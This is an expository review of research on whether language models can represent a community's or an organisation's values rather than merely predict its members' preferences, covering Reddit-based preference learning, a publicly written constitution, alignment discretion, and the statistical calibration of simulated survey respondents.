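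These improvements are large, but the test questions came from sets that survey designers had written to go together. A model that learns that people answer such questions consistently will do well on new ones of the same kind. It is harder to say whether the model could also predict that residents who complain about traffic noise want a lower speed limit, which is closer to what a town council would ask.

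### Predicting a group and acting for it

All these methods try to match the answers people gave to a survey or the replies they preferred in an experiment. If a steered model succeeds on new questions, it can predict the group's answers under those conditions. That could help a researcher try out a questionnaire, but it doesn't show that the model acts on the group's behalf. For example, an employer negotiating with a union would find an accurate forecast of its members' answers as useful as the union would.

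The method of Oh and colleagues gives the least weight to the choices on which a country's participants disagree most strongly with a general reward model. Where the participants and the reward model disagreed, the tuned version sided with the participants only 29% of the time. Oh and colleagues intended this, to avoid extreme or mistaken preferences, and they don't claim that the remaining disagreements represent a country's authentic values. This may be a sensible choice for a developer, but a representative who gave her constituents' views less weight the more unusual they were would have to answer to them for it, and the participants had no say in the weights. Finding out whether a model follows a group's own commitments and rules requires separate tests, such as community-level benchmarks.

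## What does it take to represent the values of a community or an organisation?

A model that could predict every member's vote would still need more information to represent the group. In the vote on guest parking, it needed the two-thirds rule. This example supports the more general argument that even an accurate distribution of members' preferences does not determine what a group stands for.

### Two co-operatives with the same survey results

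Suppose two housing co-operatives, Elm Court and Oak Court, each have 200 members. At both, 110 members vote for paid guest parking and 90 vote against it, and the two memberships answer every survey question in the same proportions. Elm Court's bylaws require a two-thirds majority for such a change, while Oak Court's require a simple majority. If a visitor asks whether the co-operative has decided to charge for guest parking, the correct answer is no at Elm Court and yes at Oak Court.

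If the preference distribution settled the answer, identical distributions would give identical answers. They don't, so the answer depends on at least one other thing:

position = f(preference distribution, decision rule).

The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that people with the same preferences can live under different rules, which is easy to accept because one co-operative may have inherited its bylaws from its founders and the other may have copied its own from a template. The second is that the difference in the answers reflects something about the groups' values. One could object that the visitor asked about a decision rather than values, and that the two memberships plainly value the same things.

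This objection has some force. A rule belongs to a group's values only if the group is committed to it. Elm Court may well be committed to its two-thirds rule, which protects people who moved in under the existing arrangements from being outvoted by a narrow majority. Members may think that protection is worth some lost votes. But the rule may also have survived because nobody has read the bylaws. In that case it would reflect little of what members value, though anyone speaking for the co-operative would still have to follow it.

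A longer survey could also ask about the rules, but while the answers could be evidence of a rule, they wouldn't create one. Suppose 150 members of each co-operative say that a simple majority should be enough. Elm Court would still have its two-thirds rule until its members voted to change it, even though 150 is more than the 134 votes needed. If the survey instead asked what the bylaws say, and 120 Elm Court members wrongly answered "a simple majority", the two-thirds rule would still apply.

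The survey could also record which rules the members accept and follow. This version of the reply is partly right, because rules depend on people's attitudes in the long run. A rule that everyone had ignored for thirty years would hardly bind anyone. But rules also depend on what people have done. Suppose Elm Court adopts Oak Court's bylaws but has not yet voted on parking. The members of both now want the same things and have the same bylaws, but only Oak Court has decided to charge for parking. A model would need the minutes of the last meeting to answer the visitor.

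### When the members change and the charter stays

A group's position can also stay the same while its members' preferences change. Imagine a charity whose 1950 charter commits it to giving local children free music lessons, which every member wanted at the time. The founders have since died, and 60% of today's members would rather pay for professional concerts, but amending the charter requires a two-thirds majority. The charity's purpose is therefore still to provide free music lessons.

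The charter alone doesn't fully describe the charity's values. If the members had spent the past ten years putting on concerts, reciting the charter would mislead the family, and an honest representative would explain both what the charity is supposed to do and what it does. Many communities have no charter. The values of a circle of friends or a small online forum lie mostly in the members' current habits and opinions, so a good simulation of those comes much closer to representing the community.

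Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, give a more general reason to look beyond preferences. They argue that people in a stable group often want incompatible things and live together thanks to shared ways of resolving conflict. They reject the idea that members of a society share some deep objective and disagree only because they misunderstand one another. If the paper is right, a description of what the members want leaves out how they resolve conflict, which is what makes them a group.

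### What a representative needs

A forecaster can choose any population and wait to see how its members answer, but speaking for a group requires at least five more things: a settled membership, authority to speak, a rule for resolving disagreement, a way to apply general commitments to new cases, and a way for members to object.

It isn't always obvious who is a member. Elm Court, not a researcher, has to decide whether a tenant who sublets a flat counts as one. Research on AI alignment often leaves the target population underdefined, according to *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026), which reviewed 281 papers from computational linguistics. People outside the group may also have a claim. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts as legitimate stakeholders any groups whose welfare, rights or responsibilities a decision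 materially affects. This would include the guests who have to pay for parking, although they have no vote.

A model may correctly predict that an organisation's members would approve a contract with a parking company, but an accurate prediction doesn't give it the authority to sign the contract. Human organisations divide this authority carefully, so that a secretary may announce a decision that only the members can make. A model speaking for the organisation needs similar limits on its authority.

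A rule for settling disagreement, such as Elm Court's two-thirds rule, also has to cover cases where the procedure has produced no result. In those cases the correct answer is "We have not decided", which a model trained to be helpful may tend not to give.

Charters use general words, which makes them hard to apply to new cases. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a forum moderator, who relies on written rules but also on common sense and memories of how the community handled earlier disputes. They distinguish *explicit* norms, which people can state as rules, from *implicit* norms, which people follow but can't state precisely, such as how close to stand to someone. A model given only the written rules lacks much of what a good moderator knows.

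Even the words that everyone accepts can hide disagreement. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 short written answers from people in 75 countries about how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached a quarter. But some people meant that the system should cite sources, some that it should give expert opinion, and some that it should be willing to state unpopular views. All of them might vote for a charter that said "be truthful", and many would then dislike how the system applied it. (These percentages are approximate, because two people who sorted the answers independently agreed only moderately.)

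Finally, members need to know what the model has said in their name and how to get errors corrected. A misstatement of the group's values, unlike a wrong forecast, comes to light only if a member notices it and has a way to complain.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to a cluster of four assumptions that they call *preferentist*:

1. People's behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of their preferences.
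2. A rational agent maximises expected utility, a single number that sums up its preferences.
3. An AI system aligned with one person satisfies that person's preferences.
4. An AI system aligned with several people satisfies their combined preferences.

The last assumption matters most for representing a group. They argue against it on the grounds that combined preferences may not correspond to people's welfare or to what is acceptable, and that people have an incentive to misreport what they want. They also argue that the usual methods confuse what people want overall with their judgment of whether something meets a particular norm. For example, a car owner at Oak Court may hate the new parking charge but still think the secretary should announce it accurately. Asking her only which announcement she would prefer to hear would miss this judgment.

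Their alternative is to align an AI system with standards that suit its social role and that the people concerned have negotiated and agreed on. A general-purpose assistant would have to meet the standards of a good assistant. A model that answers Oak Court's enquiries might have to meet those of a good secretary, who reports decisions accurately, distinguishes them from proposals and refers open questions to the board. This suits the parking case well because members who disagree about parking can easily agree on what a secretary should do.

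Agreement may be harder to reach in other cases. The members of a religious community may disagree about the role itself, with some wanting a spokesman who states doctrine and others wanting one who admits to doubts. Someone also has to decide which people count as stakeholders and what happens if they can't agree. And a standard that everyone accepts may still be bad, because shared ideas of what is appropriate can also stabilise bad behaviour, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge.

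A defender of preferences could answer that people have preferences about procedures as well as results. The car owner's view of the secretary's duties is then another preference, which a better questionnaire would have recorded. The defender could add that we can only tell whether people agree on a standard by finding out which standard they would choose. Relying on members' stated preferences also protects them from anyone who claims to speak for them. A leader or a software company that puts a group's "true values" above what its members say they want can easily substitute its own values.

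These are good reasons to consult people's preferences and to be suspicious of a standard that few members would choose, but they don't show that a representative should try to satisfy the members' combined preferences. If members disagree about procedures, the group needs another procedure to settle that disagreement, and asking members to choose it only postpones the problem. At some point the group has to rely on a rule already in force. It therefore seems best to use preferences to test whether members still support a charter, and to let the charter determine what a representative may say until they change it.

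### Learning from upvotes

Researchers who try to fit models to communities have mostly used records of what members like. In *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) collected about 1.4 million pairs of comments from 187 subreddits, which are discussion forums on Reddit, covering politics, gender, finance, science and history. The comments in each pair answered the same question. Readers can vote comments up or down, and the researchers treated one comment as preferred if it had at least twice as many upvotes as the other despite appearing later, since a later comment has had less time to collect votes.

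They then trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to write answers like the preferred ones. They put the forum's name before each question so the model could learn that users of r/Conservative and r/askliberal prefer different answers.

GPT-4 judged which of two answers would get more upvotes in a given forum. It preferred answers from the model trained with forum names to answers from one trained without them in 55.0% (gender) to 62.3% (history) of cases, depending on the topic. When the researchers gave the model the name of a random forum on the same broad topic, its answers won only 41.2% to 47.8% of comparisons with those it wrote under the correct name, so it had learned something about particular communities.

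It had probably not learned much. In a separate test that used real votes instead of GPT-4's judgment, a reward model predicted which of two comments the forum had preferred. Adding the forum's name raised the model's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the topic (for politics, from 63.4% to 64.2%).

Kumar and colleagues wanted community members to judge the answers but couldn't recruit enough of them, so they hired people who resembled the members, such as women who use Reddit to judge answers for r/AskWomen, and asked which answer would get more upvotes there. The judges chose the community-trained model 46.5% of the time and the other model 37.1%, and the rest were ties. The difference was largest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. Results for history were mixed, although GPT-4's judgments had shown the greatest improvement there. About 42% of the judges had not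 used the forum before, and agreement among judges was rather low, so their choices are another set of guesses about what the community prefers.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model can predict which comments are popular, not which ones follow a community's rules. The forum r/AskHistorians expects detailed academic answers with sources, while r/History has no such rule. A witty, unsourced comment might be popular in either forum, but it would break the rules of r/AskHistorians. The dataset also leaves out deleted comments, which may include the clearest examples of what each forum forbids. And because Reddit doesn't publish individual votes, Kumar and colleagues had to treat each community as if its members agreed. They warn that a model trained this way could alienate members whose views differ from the majority's.

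The benchmark *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, January 2026) tested 17 existing models on 12,149 questions from 6,919 Reddit communities. Each model received a profile of the community, written by GPT-4o from the community's popular posts and comments. The models had to pick the community's favourite answer, estimate how its support was divided among the answers, write a reply in its style, and identify which community had produced a given pattern of votes. The table shows five models' results on the tasks with a definite answer.

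| Model | Picks the favourite answer | Jensen–Shannon divergence of estimated shares | Gives the favourite the largest share | Identifies the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.3% | 0.136 | 33.5% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.6% | 0.131 | 32.3% | 84.3% |
| Grok-4 | 37.3% | 0.114 | 34.5% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.5% | 0.113 | 9.6% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6% | 0.246 | 26.1% | 47.4% |

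Questions had four options on average, so random guessing would pick the favourite about 25% of the time. No model picked it more than 40.3% of the time. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest divergence of all 17 models, which should mean it estimated the shares best, but it gave the favourite answer the largest share less than 10% of the time. It may often have divided the support almost evenly. The communities' votes were also fairly evenly spread, with an average entropy of 1.54, compared with 2 for an even split over four options (in base 2, which Lin and Wei presumably used). A split of 60/22/12/6 has about the same entropy as that average. Its divergence from an even split is 0.116, or 0.081 if the divergence uses natural logarithms. One split is only a rough substitute for thousands of different ones, but on this estimate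 the best models did hardly better than someone who knew nothing about the communities and guessed an even split.

The high scores for identifying communities are also misleading. When Lin and Wei removed the votes and left only the question and the answers, GPT-4o kept 92% of its accuracy and DeepSeek-V3 kept 94%. These models were mostly recognising a forum's topics, which doesn't require knowing what its members prefer. Models also did worse on communities with fewer subscribers, which matters because outsiders are least likely to know the views of small communities already.

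Reddit reports only a comment's net score (upvotes minus downvotes), so Lin and Wei had to estimate the number of each. A reader may also upvote several answers or none. The estimated shares therefore don't show how many members would choose each answer. Lin and Wei suggest that future work use moderation records and adherence to written rules, which would bring the benchmark closer to testing representation.

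### A constitution from the public

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked a sample of the American public to propose and vote on principles for how a model should behave, and then trained a model on the result. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran the project.

The researchers recruited 1,002 adults representative of the United States in age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot that included such people had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicate, nonsensical,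 offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

To choose among these, the researchers used a measure called *group-aware consensus*. Software first sorted participants into groups that voted alike, and found two. The score of a statement s is the product, over the groups g, of the estimated share of each group that agrees with it:

GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s).

If 86% of each group agree with a statement, it scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. If 95% of one group and 70% of the other agree, it scores only 0.67, although average support across the two groups is over 80%. The cut-off was 0.723, so the constitution would include only the first statement, whereas a simple majority vote would have included both.

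The researchers, rather than the public, set the cut-off. Anthropic's existing constitution for its Claude models contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They wanted to make training more likely to work and the two constitutions easier to compare. But if Anthropic's constitution had contained more ideas, a public statement would have needed less agreement to be included.

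*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The measure protects a minority only if it is large enough for the software to treat as a separate group. If a religious minority made up 3% of the participants and all of them rejected a statement that everybody else accepted, the statement would still score over 0.9.

The researchers combined similar statements and rewrote them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the concepts also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public version emphasised impartiality and the needs of people with disabilities more, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

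The researchers then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seeds. Differences between the models should therefore come from the constitutions. The public and standard models scored almost the same on knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and people who talked to both found no significant difference in helpfulness. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, including disability. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence, while the standard model refused to answer.

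On the OpinionQA questions, the model trained on the public's principles matched Americans' opinions less well than the standard model did, by 2 to 3 points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model trained on the principles declined to give an opinion more often. The participants had asked for an impartial model, which wouldn't answer surveys as they would. If this explanation is correct, representing the public's values better made the model worse at simulating Americans' opinions. The effect is small and comes from a single pair of models, but it is what we would expect from the argument about the two co-operatives.

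It is less clear how closely the public model follows its constitution. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, only examples of replies that seemed to fit. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and evaluating such constitutions, also noted that no one had yet investigated how closely a model follows a specific principle.

Unlike the work on Reddit, the project had a defined population and a rule for choosing principles. The developers still decided which statements were in scope. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. The participants voted on short statements, not on the finished constitution or the model's replies, so they could not say when a reply was not what they had meant. Huang and colleagues say they avoid strong claims to represent the will of the American public, and that conflicts between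 principles will need much more human input than they had.

### The person who applies the charter

Suppose Elm Court's charter says that the co-operative should keep housing affordable and make guests welcome. A parking charge would help keep members' fees down but make guests less welcome. The charter supports both sides, so whoever applies it has to decide which commitment matters more. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls this latitude *alignment discretion* and compares it with the discretion of judges.

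They consider two replies to the same request and ask, for each principle, which reply fits it better. A principle may favour one reply, favour the other, or be indifferent. This gives three possible cases:

- *Consensus*: at least one principle favours a reply, and none favours the other.
- *Conflict*: at least one principle favours each reply.
- *Indifference*: no principle favours either reply.

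A community's or organisation's principles determine a choice only when they all support the same option. When they conflict, someone has to weigh them against each other, and when none supports one option over another, the choice has to rest on something else.

Buyl and colleagues applied this to two public datasets in which people had compared replies for safety. They used the 21 statements that had started the vote on the public constitution as principles, and GPT-4o judged which reply fitted each principle better. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the comparisons. When there was a consensus among the principles, the people who made the comparisons still went against it 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in the other.

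Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The people had not been told to follow these 21 principles, and a "consensus" may mean that one principle favours a reply and the other 20 favour neither. GPT-4o may also have misjudged how the principles applied. When it compared the replies itself, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but only because the consensus was based on its own judgments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against it 9.3% and 6.9% of the time.

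The conflicts show how people and models rank the principles. Someone who usually picks the less cruel reply over the more obedient one ranks avoiding cruelty above obedience. Buyl and colleagues worked out a ranking for each model and for the people in each dataset, then calculated the percentage of pairs of principles that the model and the people placed in opposite order. A score of 0% means the rankings are the same, and 100% means one is the reverse of the other. The table gives the results for the dataset with the higher rate of disagreement.

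| Model | Pairs of principles in a different order from people's |
|---|---|
| Reward models trained on people's choices | 14% to 21% |
| Mistral 7B, before and after training with such a reward model | 39% and 44% |
| Llama 3 8B, before and after training with such a reward model | 69% and 71% |
| GPT-4o | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% |

The reward models learned people's priorities fairly well, but training with them did not bring the language models closer to those priorities, as the small increases were within the margin of error. An organisation could therefore have its own staff judge thousands of replies and still get a model that weighs its principles differently. Even when everyone accepts a list of principles, the list does not settle how much weight each one should get. The three commercial models gave high priority to supporting democracy and respecting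 human rights, whereas the people put more weight on rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty.

Courts have the same difficulty, and they deal with it by having judges give reasons, follow earlier decisions and face appeals. Buyl and colleagues accept that discretion is unavoidable, but want developers to document it and let others review it. An organisation could do something similar on a small scale by ranking its commitments where it can, recording how it has settled past conflicts, and telling the model to refer new conflicts to a person.

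A model would first have to notice when there is a conflict. Bao and colleagues wrote 91 synthetic prompts that involved conflicting objectives, disagreement between stakeholders or missing information, and gave them to four models. By their criteria, the models handled the difficulty properly in only 13.7% of the 364 replies, for instance by asking for the missing facts instead of giving a confident answer. They designed the prompts to bring out such failures and describe the work as a demonstration, not a benchmark, so the figure doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

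### Testing a model on one organisation's rules

None of these studies gave a model an organisation's bylaws and past decisions, then checked what it said on the organisation's behalf. The work on Reddit measures popularity, and the public constitution describes what Americans want from a chatbot in general. Good results on either would be weak evidence that a model could answer enquiries for a charity or a trade union.

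A direct test would ask the model about decisions that the organisation has already made but that the model has not seen. The model would get the charter, the bylaws and the record of earlier decisions, and the people with authority to speak for the organisation would judge its answers. Some questions should have the answer "we have not decided", to detect models that always give a position. The organisation should also compare the model with a much simpler system that just quotes the most relevant passage of the charter.

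Such a test could also separate representation from simulation, much as Cao and colleagues did for knowledge of countries by swapping the names in their prompts. For Elm Court, the researcher would keep the vote at 110 to 90 and change the threshold in the bylaws from two thirds to a simple majority, which should change the model's answer from no to yes. If the researcher then restored the two-thirds rule and raised the number in favour from 110 to 125, the answer should return to no. A model that only reports what most members want would answer yes in all three cases.

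## When can simulated preferences stand in for people's own?

How accurate a simulation has to be depends on what happens to its mistakes. A researcher who uses simulated answers to plan a study will discover some of the errors when real people take part. A city that publishes simulated answers as its residents' opinion may never find out they were wrong. When a developer trains a model on simulated judgments, the errors become part of the model.

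### Piloting a study

A pilot is a small trial run that helps a researcher decide which version of a study to carry out in full. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, by Anthis and co-authors, argues for much wider use of simulation and says that models are already good enough for cautious use in pilots. Pilots are meant to turn up possibilities, so a false lead does limited harm if a human study follows. Human samples are flawed too, since they cost money, seldom represent the population well and miss the people who don't reply.

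Anthis and co-authors name five obstacles to going further. Simulated people are too alike, and models portray some groups inaccurately and are too eager to please. Models may also reach humanlike results by processes unlike people's, and may fail in situations that researchers have not studied. The lack of variety is clear in a game where each player picks a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more if the number is one below the opponent's. Models nearly always picked 19 or 20, whereas people's choices varied widely, with a median of 17. The team still considers all five problems tractable, partly because models keep improving.

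Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, are less sure that simulations make good pilot studies. They cite a test on 156 published experiments in psychology and management, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people. But the models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human studies had found none.

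Suppose a researcher simulates 100 designs, of which 10 would work on people. At those rates, about 83 designs will look promising: 8 that would work and 75 that wouldn't. Just under 10% of those 83 would work, about the same share as in the original 100, so the simulation is useless as a filter. A small human pilot that detected only 3 of the 10 working designs, and wrongly passed 5% of the other 90, would give a list on which 40% of the designs work. This comparison somewhat understates the models' performance, because it uses the highest false-positive rate of any model, 83%, and because some of the human studies probably missed real effects.

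A better approach may be to rank the designs by the size of the simulated effect and test the top few on people. Hullman and colleagues expect such rankings to be coarser than they look. In four simulated experiments they describe, a model got the direction right for 10 of 12 effects, but the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones, and many effects in social science are small. Testing only the top designs on people will also expose only the false leads. To find effective designs that the simulation missed, a researcher would have to test some of the rejected ones too.

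Simulations are safest for finding faults in a questionnaire. If simulated respondents misread a question, the researcher can reread it and judge whether people would misread it too. This check hardly depends on whether the model gives each answer as often as people do.

### Checking a simulation and correcting it

When researchers use a model to estimate a population's views, no later study will catch the errors. They usually defend the estimate by showing that the model's answers resembled people's in some earlier test. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation, and argue that it can't support firm conclusions however close the resemblance is. The earlier test may have been in the model's training data, which researchers rarely check. If it was, the model will do worse on new questions.

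Small errors can also distort results if they are correlated with something the researcher is studying. Suppose people on the left and people on the right both give a charity $50 on average, but a model predicts $52 for the left and $48 for the right. If the groups are the same size, the overall average is exactly right and each group's average is off by only 4%, but the simulation shows a $4 political difference that doesn't exist. In a demonstration that Hullman and colleagues cite, labels that were 90% accurate led to 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To rule out such errors, a researcher would have to know how people answer the new question, which would make the simulation unnecessary.

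The alternative is *statistical calibration*, which means asking some real people the new question and using their answers to correct the simulation. Suppose a city wants to know what share of its residents support a new tram line. It has a model answer as each of a very large sample of residents, and the simulated answers average 0.62. It then surveys 200 residents chosen at random, of whom half say yes, so the human mean is 0.50. For those same 200 people, the simulated answers average 0.60. The corrected estimate is

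human mean + w × (simulated mean for the large sample − simulated mean for the 200),

where w is the weight given to the simulation. With w = 1, this is 0.50 + (0.62 − 0.60) = 0.52.

One way to read this result is that the model overstated support by 0.10 among the people the city could check, so the city subtracts 0.10 from the 0.62. Another is that the model predicts slightly less support for the tram among the 200 residents than among residents in general, so the city raises the 200 residents' average a little.

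This works even if the model is inaccurate. The two simulated means have the same expected value whatever errors the model makes, so their difference adds no bias. But the 200 people must come from the same population as the large sample, and their answers must not be in the model's training data. If the city had surveyed only tram passengers, the corrected figure would still be too high.

### What a weak simulator is worth

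The correction removes the model's bias, but it makes the estimate more precise only if the simulated answers contain information about the real ones. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) calculate the gain in precision in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. Let r be the correlation between people's real and simulated answers, and σ² the variance of the real ones. With the best weight and a very large simulated sample, the variance of the estimate falls from σ²/200 to σ²(1 − r²)/200. The 200 people then give an estimate as precise as 200/(1 − r²) people would without a simulation.

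| Correlation r | Worth of 200 people, best weight | Worth of 200 people, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 202 | 111 |
| 0.2 | 208 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 267 | 200 |
| 0.7 | 392 | 333 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 | 1,000 |

The last column assumes that the simulated answers vary as much as the real ones. The difference between a real and a simulated answer then has a variance of 2σ²(1 − r), so the 200 people are worth 200/(2(1 − r)). When r is below 0.5, the city would do better to throw the simulation away than to give it full weight. (Simulated answers usually vary less than people's, which makes the loss smaller.)

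So the corrected 0.52 may be a worse estimate than the plain 0.50. The best weight is about 0.2 if r is 0.2, which gives an estimate of 0.504, and about 0.5 if r is 0.5, which gives 0.51.

With the right weight, a weak simulator does little harm, but it saves few interviews. At a correlation of 0.2, it saves the city eight. In Suchecki and Florès's study, the simulated Europeans' answers correlated with those of the real individuals at 0.28 at best. At that correlation, 200 people would provide as much information as 217 would without the simulator. Even a perfect estimate of the average answer for people of each description would have raised the correlation only to 0.44, making 200 people as informative as 248. Chen and colleagues show that when both answers and predictions are yes-or-no, no other method that is unbiased in large samples can produce more precise estimates from the same predictions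 than this weighting does.

The city also has to estimate the best weight from its 200 respondents, and it may get it wrong. Mani, Xu and colleagues calculate in *No Free Lunch* (2025) when the risk is worth taking. If the answers follow a normal distribution, the correlation r must be greater than 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of real people. The threshold is 0.07 for 200 people but 0.24 for 20, so a simulation is least certain to help when human data are scarcest. Using the same people to choose the weight and calculate the margin of error can also make that margin too narrow. Splitting the sample avoids this, but raises the required correlation for 200 people to 0.10. Survey statisticians have known such methods since at least the 1970s, and Mani and colleagues point out that the correction is equivalent to two standard survey estimators.

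Gains in practice have been small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions in moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data was as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions, roughly what one would expect if simulated and human decisions had a correlation of 0.35. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) started from 100 human responses and gained up to 14%. Better prompts and fine-tuning would help by raising the correlation, which is why *Beyond the Mean* (2026) treats them as complements to statistical correction. But no simulator can reach a correlation of 1, because people give different answers to the same question on different days.

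*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that simulated answers cost almost nothing, so researchers can use much larger samples and detect smaller effects. But these are effects in the simulated population. With a million simulated residents and no correction, the city would report support of 62%, with a margin of error of 0.1 points, although only half of the real people it surveyed said yes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, tested eleven models on four tasks and found that simulating more people reduced random variation but not systematic error. The match with the real population stopped improving at about 50 to 100 simulated people.

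Claims about how much human data a model is worth may also refer to its *equivalent sample size*, which *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) defines as the amount of human data a conventional algorithm would need to train on to predict as well as the model. If the behaviour is hard to predict, the algorithm might need data from thousands of people to match a model that predicts rather badly. That model would have a large equivalent sample size but add very little to the city's 200 interviews.

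### Different analysts, different answers

A researcher who simulates a survey has to choose a model, a prompt, the facts to include about each person and the amount of randomness. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) tested how much these choices matter by simulating 85 real people in 252 different ways. These people had completed two psychological scales, one on whether the world is just and one on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans, and their real scores on the two correlated at 0.26. In the simulations, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

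The most accurate set-up used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave a correlation of 0.24. Raising the temperature to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 gave 0.00. A researcher also couldn't find a good set-up by testing it on a different task, because set-ups that ranked people more accurately on belief in a just world were slightly worse at reproducing the correlation between the scales. Cummins also reran part of the study that introduced silicon samples, using 66 set-ups. The agreement between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

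Part of the spread in the first experiment is less concerning because a sample of 85 people doesn't determine a correlation very precisely either. When Cummins split the sample randomly in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, while the simulated correlations were typically off by 0.26. But researchers can choose a simulation set-up after seeing its results, whereas they can't choose which people to survey that way. In 99.7% of the splits, at least one simulation matched one half's correlation more closely than the other half did, so a researcher who tries enough set-ups will nearly always find one that seems to work.

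Statistical calibration removes much of this danger. The 200 interviews keep the estimate centred on the residents' real views whichever set-up the city chooses, and a poor choice only makes the estimate less precise. This no longer holds if the city tries many set-ups on the same 200 people and reports the result it likes best. The city should therefore choose the set-up in advance, or use one group of people to choose it and another to make the estimate.

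Results can also change when the researcher changes nothing. If the model draws its answers at random, a small simulation will come out differently each time, but averaging many runs solves this. Many studies don't measure this variation. For example, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) collected only one answer for each respondent and question in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, and acknowledge that they did not estimate how much repeated runs would differ. Averaging doesn't help when a company updates its model, as happened to Bisbee and colleagues in 2023, but a researcher can avoid that by keeping a copy of an open model. Even repeatable results don't show that a model matches people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites two small models whose ratings were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with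 a human panel's.

### Feedback for training another model

In 2022 Bai and co-authors introduced Anthropic's constitutional AI method, which trains an assistant to be harmless using comparisons made by a model instead of human raters. This kind of training is now called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In 2023 Lee and co-authors at Google found that people liked summaries from a model trained this way about as much as those from a model trained on human feedback. AlpacaFarm, which Dubois and co-authors released the same year, used models in place of raters so that researchers could compare training methods cheaply. The methods ranked in nearly the same order as they did with human feedback. Researchers could therefore use AlpacaFarm as a pilot and then repeat the best method with human raters.

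A single model judge was too consistent to imitate a group of people, so Dubois and co-authors used several judges with different prompts and reversed a quarter of the judgments at random. This matters because a reward model can preserve a 60/40 split between raters only if the comparisons contain it. A judge that always picks the majority's favourite turns the split into 100/0, and the gap between the two replies' scores keeps growing as long as training continues. The minority's view is then lost before reinforcement learning begins. Random reversals restore some disagreement, but they make every pair look like a 75/25 split, whether people divide 55/45 or 95/5.

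Later work has tested how often model judges agree with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* summarises an early, much-cited result of over 80% agreement on general chat. Agreement can be much lower on specialised tasks. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three models with the majority view of three experts on 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts 75.3% of the time, Gemini-2.5-Pro 73.9% and Claude-4-Sonnet 50.0%, which was barely better than chance.

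Such figures can overstate how closely a model's judgments match those of individual people. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model judging the quality of arguments agreed with the majority of human raters 72.0% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 56.0% of the time. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), which found a smaller difference of this kind, explains that combining people's judgments removes individual variation, so a majority is easier to agree with than a person. If people divided about 67 to 33 on every pair of arguments, two of them would agree 56% of the time. A judge that matched the majority 72% of the time would agree with a randomly chosen person only about 58% of the time.

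Adding more judges doesn't reliably help, because a majority vote can't correct errors that most of the judges share. In the study of research tasks, the majority vote of the three models agreed with the experts 69.2% of the time, less often than the best model alone. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot replies, found that a vote among eight untrained judges was less accurate than one small judge trained on human preferences.

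These studies treat the raters as one group, but some of the disagreement among raters is between social groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared the ratings of 23 open models with 43,402 ratings from 971 people, who had judged how offensive, polite or intimate texts were on five-point scales. When the prompt named no group, the models were closest to white raters and to raters with a college degree, and equally close to men and women. Among post-trained models, the average alignment score was 0.047 higher for white raters than for Black raters, a gap equivalent to moving 19 answers in 100 by one step on the scale.

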